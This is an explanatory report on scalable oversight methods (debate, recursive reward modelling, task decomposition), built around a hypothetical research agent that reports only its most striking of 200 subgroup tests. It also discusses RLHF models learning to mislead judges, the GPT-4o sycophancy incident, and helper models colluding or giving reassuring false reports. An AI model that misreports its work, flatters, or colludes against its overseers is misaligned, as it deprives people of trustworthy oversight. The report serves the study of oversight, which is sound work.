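# What debate, recursive reward modelling and task decomposition assume about tasks and about the models that help to judge them

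## What problem do debate, recursive reward modelling and task decomposition address?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback on AI work that people cannot judge unaided. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate a model's outputs as good or bad, then training the model to produce more of what they rated good. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones.

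Debate, recursive reward modelling and task decomposition are three proposals for what to do when a person can't judge a model's work unaided. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind set out versions of all three in 2018. In this report, the judge is the person whose verdict sets the reward, or a weaker model standing in for that person. In debate, two models argue about an answer before the judge. In recursive reward modelling, models that have already learned easier tasks help the judge to evaluate a harder one. In task decomposition, the judge splits the task into sub-tasks, gets each one solved or checked separately, and combines the results. A helper model is any AI component whose output the judge uses to reach a verdict.

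### How a model learns from human verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score for it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In Go, the rules of the game determine the score. Most useful work has no rules that do this, and paying people to score every attempt would cost far too much.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round the cost with a second network, the reward model. A person sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each output a score r, and it predicts the person's choice from the scores:

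P(person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The main model then trains to maximise the predicted score, and people need to look at only a small fraction of what it does. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were clips of one or two seconds from Atari games and robot simulations. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

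The people in that experiment needed only to recognise a backflip, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing how to make the robot do one. The method also allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but consistent mistakes in one direction don't, and training the reward model provides no way to distinguish them from preferences.

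### Where the verdicts stop being reliable

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do with them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They can't perform others, such as a backflip, but can judge the result. In a third group, a person can't tell whether the work is right even when shown the finished result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. One could wait some years to see how the economy did, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback.

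The example used throughout is invented, adapted from the social-science agent in Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. An AI agent receives survey data on a job-training programme and has to find out whether the programme raises earnings. It returns a research report, the cleaned data, several thousand lines of code and the conclusion that the programme raised the earnings of women over forty, with a p-value of 0.01. The agent in fact tested 200 subgroups and reported only the most striking result. If the programme had no effect on anybody, chance alone would produce about two p-values of 0.01 or lower in 200 tests. So the p-value gives the conclusion very little support, even though every number in the agent's report is correct.

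The same agent might also write an honest report that finds no clear effect. A judge with an hour to compare the two may well prefer the one with the definite finding. The reward model then learns to score definite findings highly, and the agent learns to produce them, whether or not it wants to deceive anybody.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The true reward is whether the work is correct, the human reward is how a person with limited time would judge it, and the proxy reward is what the reward model computes. A model can exploit the gap between the proxy reward and the human reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which an agent was trained against a frozen reward model,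 and its predicted score climbed while its real game score collapsed. Fresh human comparisons during training help in that case, because a person watching the game can see that something has gone wrong. They don't help with the gap between the human verdict and the truth, because a judge who never asks about discarded subgroups, for example, will repeat the same mistake in every new comparison.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may even make the remaining errors harder to find. Judges penalise the errors they notice, so training removes those and leaves mostly errors that judges miss.

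It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check each answer to questions about long passages, and found that training raised approval with hardly any gain in correctness. In one version, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reviewed the code and reported serious faults in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training saw a version so short that it lacked the answer in roughly 86–88% of cases. With these faults repaired, and with a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the original paper's settings and did not repeat the human study, but the original numbers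 are now poor evidence about ordinary training. Those numbers are still an unintended example of what can happen when whatever sets the reward lacks the information needed to judge.

The critics accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one case. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with several other changes. The model began to flatter users and to validate their doubts and anger. Trials with a small group of users had looked good, and although some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably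 added to the shift. People could recognise this failure once they looked for it, so it is a milder problem than the one the research reports.

### Three ways to have the report judged

Under task decomposition, the judge would not ask "is this conclusion sound?" in one go. The judge would ask whether the data match their source, whether the code computes what the text describes, how many analyses the agent ran, and whether the result survives a correction for that number. Copies of a model answer these questions separately and the judge combines the answers. (Iterated amplification, a training method built on this idea, then trains the model to imitate the whole arrangement.)

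Recursive reward modelling would first train models on narrower jobs that people can judge, such as reviewing code or checking statistics. Those models then examine the report and give their findings to the judge, who uses them to score the report. The score trains the agent that wrote it.

In debate, a second model, the critic, would earn its reward by beating the author. The critic might object that the author picked the subgroup after seeing the results. If the author denied it, the critic might point to the place in the run log where the 200 tests begin. The judge would read a few lines of the log and rule on those. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a large software change, where the argument narrows until the judge need only check which version of a library is running.

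### What has to hold for the verdict to be right

These methods assume that the hard judgement can be divided into easier ones, or that an argument about it leads to a point the judge can settle. They also assume that the models that help the judge do their jobs honestly, or that something in the arrangement keeps them in check. Either assumption can fail even if the other holds.

Suppose first that every helper is honest and competent. The judge asks for five robustness checks on the earnings result, and all five pass. Suppose also that each check would still pass one time in five if the result were false. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five would pass a false result is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000, so the judge can be confident. But if all five rest on the same faulty earnings records, they may pass or fail together, in which case the chance is one in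 five. The judge can then reach the wrong conclusion even though each helper answered its own question correctly, because the split treated connected evidence as separate. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for existing methods, and add that some sub-questions will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

Now suppose that the task splits perfectly, so the judge only needs to know how many analyses were run, which the run log records. The log has forty thousand lines, so the judge has a helper model read it. The helper wrongly reports a single analysis, and the judge gets the answer wrong even though the question was clear and had a definite answer. The helper's training may have rewarded reassuring answers, or the helper may be a copy of the agent that wrote the report and favour that agent's work. The second case would be collusion, in which models that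 are meant to check each other cooperate against the judge.

An aligned helper tries to do its assigned job, even when its errors would go unnoticed. It can still fail through lack of ability, for example by searching the code honestly and missing a bug. Whether any helper could have found the bug with reasonable effort depends on the task.

### Some terms from complexity theory and game theory

To state the assumptions about tasks exactly, researchers use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), they usually start by assuming that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI.

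Complexity theorists treat an algorithm as "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, however hard the proof is to find. Leike and colleagues give the example of a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponential time with known algorithms, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

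The definition of NP requires an easily checked proof only when the answer is yes. If the question is "Does the code contain a bug that changes the result?", someone can prove a yes by pointing to the line, correcting it and running the code again. If the answer is no, there may be no short proof.

PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. A machine that tested each of the roughly 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits in turn would never finish in practice, but it would only need to store the current number, the running count and a little working. PSPACE contains all of NP, because a machine can try every possible proof in turn and reuse the same memory. Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE are all different, though nobody has proved it.

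Irving and colleagues draw an analogy in which the human judge takes the place of the fast algorithm. Tasks that people can do correspond to P, and tasks that people can only judge correspond to NP. They are explicit that it is an analogy. Unlike a checking algorithm, a human judge can get tired or be swayed by good prose.

We need game theory to analyse how competing helpers behave. In a zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses. The table below shows a toy version for the research report. Each cell gives the author's payoff, and the critic's payoff is the negative of that number.

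| | Critic reads the log | Critic reads only the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Author discloses all 200 tests | 0 | 0 |
| Author hides 199 of them | −1 | +1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the author discloses and the critic reads the log, their strategies form an equilibrium, because the author would lose a point by switching to hiding and the critic would gain nothing by switching to the prose. If the author hides and the critic reads the prose, their strategies do not form an equilibrium, because the critic would do better by switching to the log.

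The theory of debate uses two related ideas, dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Reading the log is dominant for this critic, but disclosure is not dominant for the author, who does better by hiding if the critic reads only the prose. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will see it and give the best reply. An author who had to commit first would disclose, because the critic's best reply is to read the log.

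An equilibrium describes where play can settle, but training may not bring two models there. Irving and colleagues hope that it will in debate. The equilibrium also depends on what the players can do. If the log is too long for any critic to search in the time allowed, the −1 in the table becomes +1, and hiding is the author's best choice whatever the critic does.

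## When can a hard task be split into parts that can be judged separately?

Task decomposition is based on factored cognition, which means breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people or models can solve hard problems this way, even if each does only a small piece of the work and none understands the whole problem.

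*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 AI safety course in Paris, describes a thought experiment in which a person who knows no theoretical physics gets fifteen minutes to answer a research question about supersymmetry, and fails. The person is then given a hundred assistants, each with average knowledge and fifteen minutes, and each of those assistants gets a hundred more. These two layers come to 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of work, but nobody knows whether any number of layers would be enough to answer the question.

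### How iterated amplification trains a model

In their 2018 paper on amplifying weak experts, Christiano and colleagues described iterated amplification for a person H and a model X that answers questions. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it. A copy of X answers.
2. H reads the answer and asks another sub-question, and so on for a fixed number of times.
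3. H combines the sub-answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to give that same answer when it sees only the original question.

The next round starts with the new X. Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, because H with several copies of X should do better than X alone. Step 4 is the distillation, which turns the team's slow work into a model that answers at once.

At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only simple questions. X learns those answers, and H can then use them to answer slightly harder questions. X learns the new answers too, and the cycle repeats. If each answer draws on five sub-answers, an answer after ten rounds depends on nearly ten million questions at the lowest level, although nobody ever writes out the whole tree of questions.

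AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, learns in a similar loop. It searches through possible moves to improve on its network's first guess, then trains the network to imitate the result of the search. However, AlphaZero has a standard outside the loop, because the rules of the game determine who won. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines answers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts.

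Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known solutions. In one of them, the model sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to find where an item ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. H splits this by asking where the item is after 20 shuffles, and then where an item in that position goes after 20 more. Each of those questions splits again, down to single shuffles that H can look up. In the other puzzles, the model had to:

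- find the shortest route between two points in a network
- find the label of the group that a point belongs to
- work out a variable defined through a chain of other variables
- add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern

A short program acted as H, and a second model learned to imitate its choices so that the researchers could call the program less often. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions.

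A model can learn to solve a problem from a teacher that only knows how to split it. But the researchers who showed this chose puzzles that split cleanly, and they wrote that their results were not evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### What the task has to be like

The parts must be easier to judge than the whole. For example, twenty shuffles are easier to follow than forty. But if a judge splits "is the earnings result sound?" into "was the method suitable?" and "is the effect believable?", each new question is about as hard as the original.

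Each part must also make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest. A helper can read a single function in the research agent's code and check whether it computes an average correctly. But to check whether the function averages over the right people, the helper may also need to read another file that defines the sample.

The judge then needs a reliable aggregation rule, which gives the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. "All must be true" and "a majority must be true" are simple examples. Often there is no simple rule, for instance when the judge must weigh a strong result against a doubtful data source.

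Finally, the judge must be able to learn everything that matters to the verdict from the answers about the parts. Suppose the judge cuts the agent's 40,000-line run log into 40 pieces and asks 40 helpers, one per piece, whether they see anything wrong. If the 200 subgroup tests are spread evenly, each helper sees five, which looks like ordinary work, and all 40 report no problem. If the judge instead asks how many tests each piece contains, the answers add up to 200, which makes the problem obvious. So the same split can work or fail depending on the question, and the judge may need to suspect the problem already to ask the right one.

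*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model has to find the second-smallest number in a very long list. Suppose one piece of the list contains 1, 8 and 9 and another contains 2, 6 and 7. If each helper returns only the second-smallest number in its own piece, the judge gets 8 and 6 and can't recover the right answer, 2. The judge could find it if each helper returned its two smallest numbers, which are 1 and 8 from the first piece and 2 and 6 from the second.

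They also express the requirements as a formula. Call the share of the ideal score that a system keeps its fidelity. Then:

overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregation fidelity × model fidelity

Task fidelity is the share that remains if every part gets a perfect answer and the best available combiner puts the answers together. Aggregation fidelity compares the actual combiner with the best one, given the same perfect answers. Model fidelity is the share that remains when the helpers' real answers replace the perfect ones. If these were 0.7, 0.95 and 0.9, the overall fidelity would be their product, about 0.6. Better helpers and better combining could raise this to at most 0.7, because the split itself loses the other 30%.

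### What happens when parts lose their context

Two early experiments show how splitting a task can lose information from real texts. Their success rates are out of date, since one used people without AI help in 2020 and the other used GPT-3 in 2021. The reasons for their failures are still useful, because many come from the texts rather than from the people or the model doing the work.

Ought (2020), a non-profit that did much of the early work on factored cognition, tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. In either case, the expert built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one sub-claim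 with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

When people saw only the claim, they guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance. Ought then analysed 49 arguments with up to two levels, using a passing threshold chosen after seeing the data. At that threshold the test looks cautious but useful, as 10 of the 24 true claims passed and only 1 of the 25 false ones did. At another reasonable setting, 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

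Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which is a serious problem when every step must pass. For example, if each sound step independently has an 80% chance of being accepted, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41% of the time.

In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and none could express the gap in the argument.

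Other steps were misleading without the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations that called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and was hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. In the general pattern Ought described, the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone but less than 10% likely given the full review.

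In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had similar problems with whole novels. They cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and repeated the process until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels, and the model trained on both. They judged each summary using only the text it was made from, which at higher levels meant other summaries. Otherwise, people would have had to read whole books, and each data point would have cost over 50 times as much.

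For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the individual steps, because errors built up from level to level. These errors were hard to catch because people judging a step saw only the text being summarized at that step. If a passage summary contains a mistake, a higher-level summary that repeats it is still faithful to its source, so the judge will approve it.

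Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book itself, with the model's summaries as an aid. One obstacle was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested could take in 128,000.

Longer inputs would help with some of the errors. In summarising a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook a request for a character's hand for a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A slow build-up of love or resentment is harder to catch, because even if it is a major theme of the book, each hint of it may be too small to include in a chapter summary. The research agent's report could have the same problem. If the agent makes thirty small choices about the data, each defensible but all pushing the estimate upwards, a helper who checks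 only one of them will find nothing wrong.

### Where splitting helps and hurts language models

A developer can often repair a bad split by finding the step that fails. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that Ought built for this. The developer runs the split task on research papers for which the correct answers are known, splits the failing step further or changes its instructions, and tries again. On papers held back for testing, this raised accuracy from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing.

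These are large gains, but the developer had the correct answers throughout. A judge of work that nobody can check directly doesn't have them, so can't identify the failed step in the same way. Combining correct sub-answers can also go wrong. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Press and colleagues, who found that a language model got the full question wrong about 40% of the time even when it had answered every sub-question correctly.

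Most of the gains in 2023 came from helping the model use long texts. Models have improved at this since, so splitting may now matter less. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which they split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference to looking up a value in a list. It usually helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, and weaker models with a split input could match or beat a stronger model that read everything at once. It hurt performance at identifying characters from dialogue, because the clues lay in different pieces.

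Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a model's performance on one long input worsens faster than in proportion to the input's length, while the loss from splitting it into pieces of a fixed size grows only in proportion. If both assumptions hold, splitting must give better results beyond some length. But the experiments are weaker evidence about which tasks can be split, because Xu and colleagues couldn't measure task fidelity directly. They estimated it from how far the split results departed from the unsplit ones, so saying that the dialogue task is hard to split partly restates the result.

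In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of single agents and teams, across 260 combinations of model, task and team arrangement. They gave both the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web browsing, a team whose members exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning task in a game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

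When a team shares a fixed budget, each member can do less reasoning, and members have to compress information into messages. Teams also amplified errors, by a factor of 17.2 when members worked separately and then pooled their results, and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the results before combining them. Using a team generally lowered performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

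Kim and colleagues' statistical model of these results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. So the kind of task seems to predict fairly well whether splitting helps, but not how much. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) also found that the right way to split depended on the task, and that using a stronger model to solve the parts improved performance more than using one to choose the split.

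These experiments measured whether a team could solve a task, not whether a judge could tell that the solution was right. A split that makes an agent slower or less accurate may still be worthwhile if it leaves a record that a person can check. The 45% threshold also applies to agents that can do much of the task alone, so we can't infer much from it about a judge who can't do the task and needs the split to assess the result at all.

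### How errors add up across the parts

Even if the split is perfect, the helpers will make mistakes. For example, suppose a task has 100 parts, all of which must be right, and a helper gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The judge could ask three helpers about each part and take the majority answer, which is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 100 parts are right rises to about 97%.

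But if the three helpers are copies of one model, they may well make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each helper's errors are common to all three. Then all three have a 0.5% chance of being wrong together on each part, which voting can't correct, and the chance that the whole task is right falls to about 60%.

| How the judge gets each answer | Chance that all 100 parts are right |
|---|---|
| One helper | 37% |
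| Majority of three, independent errors | 97% |
| Majority of three, half of the errors shared | 60% |
| Majority of any number, half of the errors shared | at most 61% |

The judge can get as close to certainty as the number of votes allows if the votes' errors are independent, but extra votes soon stop helping if the votes share the same errors. For example, if shared errors leave a 0.5% chance of misjudging each of 100 parts, and mistakes on different parts are independent, the chance of judging every part correctly is only about 61%.

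The results also depend heavily on the aggregation rule. If the conclusion needed only a majority of the 100 parts to be right, an error rate of 1% would hardly matter. (Researchers call an argument stable if small errors in its sub-claims have little effect on its conclusion.)

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

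Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its errors go to a single wrong answer (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins is:

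1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power of the number of moves. The error rate in the experiment was roughly one in 1,000. With p = 0.999 and k = 1, which means taking the first answer, the chance of a perfect solution is practically zero. With k = 2 it is about 35%, and with k = 3 it is about 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more answers per move.

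With k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the system solved the puzzle without an error. It also discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had usually gone wrong when it produced one. Discarding these answers barely lowered the average error rate, but the first two votes on a move were less often both wrong.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method about as well as any task could. Every prompt included the strategy, so no call had to work one out. The position of the 20 disks takes up very little space and contains all the information about earlier moves that the next call needs. Each move has one right answer, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. It then combines the answers by making the moves in order.

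The errors were also close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 sample moves, the model never got the same move wrong both times. However, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, then by the same formula that answer wins the vote about 77% of the time with k = 3 and about 98% of the time with k = 10. This is unlikely with disks on pegs, but easier to imagine with a question like "was it reasonable to leave out people who moved house during the job-training programme?", where most copies of a model might make the same mistake.

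Splitting worked well on the Towers of Hanoi but badly on the planning task that Kim and colleagues tested, although both consist of steps that depend on earlier steps. The computing budgets were very different. Kim and colleagues held theirs fixed, while Meyerson and colleagues collected at least three answers for each of a million moves. The Towers of Hanoi also came with a strategy and a short, complete description of the situation at every step. A long chain of dependent steps is therefore not necessarily a problem for decomposition. It seems to matter more whether each step can pass on everything the next one needs.

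Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a known plan) from insight (finding the plan). Their main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary extension, models also proposed ways to split multiplications of large numbers and voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising, but multiplication is another task with a known method and a definite answer.

### Judgement that nobody can write out as steps

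A common objection to factored cognition is that much expert judgement doesn't consist of small steps, or at least not ones the expert could write down. An experienced economist might read the job-training report and find the effect on earnings too large to believe, without being able to list the reasons. If the judge's sub-questions cover only what people can put into words, they miss this kind of judgement.

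*AGISF Week 4* uses a chess game to argue that good heuristics seem to matter more than many people working in parallel. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played online against "the World", a large group of amateurs with strong players to coordinate them, and won. It also expresses doubt that GPT-2 could beat GPT-3, even with the best techniques for reasoning in steps. Both examples suggest that many weak contributions combined may not equal one strong one.

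Christiano and colleagues reply that iterated amplification only needs a team of copies to do better than a single copy of the current model. If ten copies together are just 10% better than one, the next model can learn from them. The World's game against Kasparov would meet this standard if the World played better than one of its members would have alone, but the result of the game doesn't show whether it did. The copies can also work one after another, so tasks that have to be done in order are not ruled out.

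This reply is right about a single round, but the method needs the gains to continue over many rounds. In each round a new model learns to imitate the team, and in the puzzle experiments it was always somewhat less accurate than the team. If the team is 10% better than the old model and the new model is 10% worse than the team, the new model is slightly worse than the old one, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The team also has to be better in fact, not just in the opinion of the person in charge, because otherwise the next model learns the team's mistakes.

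Another reply is that the trained model doesn't have to think in steps. It learns to give the team's answer by whatever means work, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole. They consider this important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But the model is harder to check than the team, because its answer comes without the sub-questions and sub-answers that a judge could inspect.

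The economist could also take the place of H. She would then use her judgement when combining the sub-answers, without anyone having to write it down. This would work if the sub-answers contained whatever would have made her suspicious. But if the clue was an odd figure in an appendix, and no helper thought the figure worth reporting, she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Meyerson and colleagues note that everything a language model does already consists of simple operations on a processor. Those operations are not much help to a judge, who can check a multiplication but can't tell from it whether a report is honest. Meyerson and colleagues hope that most problems have a useful level between the whole task and the processor operations, with steps that are small but still expressed in language. They leave open which tasks can't be split this way.

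*AGISF Week 4* takes the more modest position that factored cognition can help people verify the work of systems about as capable as they are, even if it can't solve every problem. In the job-training example, a judge without an economist's intuition can still find out that the agent ran 200 tests and reported one. But after the judge has settled every such question, someone may still have to decide whether the effect is believable, which requires judging the report as a whole.

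## What does recursive reward modelling assume about judging work?

Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of a report but not the writing. One agent writes the whole report, in whatever way earns the highest score. The judge then gives a verdict on the whole report, assisted by models trained to help evaluate it.

### How one agent helps to train the next

Leike and colleagues describe a series of agents, A1, A2, A3 and so on:

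1. The judge trains A1 by ordinary reward modelling, on a job whose results the judge can assess unaided.
2. A2 attempts a harder job. A1 examines the result and helps the judge, for example by summarising it, supplying background facts or solving a sub-problem.
3. The judge scores A2's work with this help. A reward model learns from the scores, and A2 trains to get high scores from the reward model.
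4. A2 then helps the judge to score A3's work, and the cycle repeats.

Every agent except the last therefore helps to judge the next one. In the job-training example, A3 could be the research agent, while A2 reviews its reports and A1 checks the reviews. If a review claims that the run log contains 200 subgroup tests, A1 finds the relevant lines and shows them to the judge, who can check A1's work by reading only a few lines. With A1's help, the judge can tell which reviews make true and important claims, and can train A2 to write better reviews. The judge then uses A2's reviews to score A3's reports, and uses those scores to train A3.

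Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling a form of iterated amplification in which reward modelling replaces imitation. Imitation requires the person and the helpers to produce a good answer between them, whereas reward modelling only requires them to recognise one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a whole fantasy novel, while helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

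This makes the method suitable for some tasks that are hard to do in pieces. But splitting the evaluation can lose context just as splitting the task can, so a helper's summary may leave out a theme that builds up slowly.

### How much easier judging has to be

Recursive reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean taking less labour, fewer insights or fewer computing steps. Leike and colleagues also require each helper's job to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate. Otherwise, to train a research agent, for example, the judge would already need a fully trained research agent.

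Recursive reward modelling also depends on how much easier the judging gets at each level. Suppose it would take 100 hours to judge the report unaided, and the judge has one hour. If judging a helper's work takes half as long as judging the work it helps with, seven levels of helpers are enough. If it takes 95% as long, the judge needs 90 levels, and each level can introduce new mistakes.

*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small helper model trained only to detect whether an answer misquotes values from a table. The training answers had yes-or-no labels, and the researchers created some of the faulty ones by inserting wrong values. A helper like this could compare every number in the research agent's report with the data. However, the misleading report on women over forty would pass, because every number in it is correct.

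### What happens to an aspect that nobody checks

Between them, the helpers therefore have to check every aspect of the result. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation leaves one out, the new agent might push it in an arbitrary direction.

Suppose the judge's helpers check the code, the correction for multiple tests and the clarity of the writing, but nobody checks which people the agent left out of the data. The agent could leave out everyone who quit the programme early, which would make the programme look more effective if those people tended to earn less. The report would still pass all three checks, so a judge who likes definite findings may score it higher than an honest one.

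Let C be the quality of everything the judge checks and U the quality of everything else. The report is worth C + U, but the agent's reward depends only on C. A change that raises C by 1 and lowers U by 10 makes the report worse by 9 but raises the reward by 1, so training reinforces it.

An aspect of the work that the judge doesn't check is most at risk of getting worse when it trades off against something the judge rewards. Without such a trade-off it may stay the same, and it may improve if it tends to improve along with something the judge does check.

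Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split up the evaluation and another point out what the proposal omits. They also suggest judging proposals by their later results in the real world. A critic can show that a proposal is incomplete by naming something it omits, but there is usually no short proof that nothing else is missing.

### What one more helper adds

Leike and colleagues compare the method to logical statements built from "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes a report x and the judge checks it. This is like showing that

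∃x φ(x)

which means that there is a report x that passes the check φ. Now add a helper whose job is to raise objections. The statement becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is a report x that withstands every objection y". With another helper, which answers objections, it becomes

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z)

or "there is a report x such that, for every objection y, there is a good answer z". Each further helper adds one more switch between "there is" and "for all".

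If there were a million possible objections to a report and a million possible answers to each, a judge would have to consider 10^12 combinations to check them all. With ideal helpers, the judge needs to see only the strongest objection and the best answer to it.

In complexity theory, statements with a single "there is" cover the problems in NP if the proposals are short and the check is fast. Most researchers believe that each extra switch allows harder problems. If the number of switches can grow with the length of the question, the statements cover all of PSPACE. Leike and colleagues add that a finite number of switches can express basically any formal statement that mathematicians care about, which suggests that the method could apply very widely.

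The analogy assumes that the helper finds the best move, which here is the strongest objection. If a weaker objection fails, a stronger one might still succeed. If the helper finds a fatal objection in only 60% of the reports that have one, the evaluator will accept the other 40%.

Leike and colleagues also cite the common belief that P and NP differ as support for the assumption that judging is easier. This support is limited. If P and NP differ, some problems are much harder to solve than to check, but writing a research report or designing an economic policy may not be among them.

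### Which kinds of work are easier to judge than to produce?

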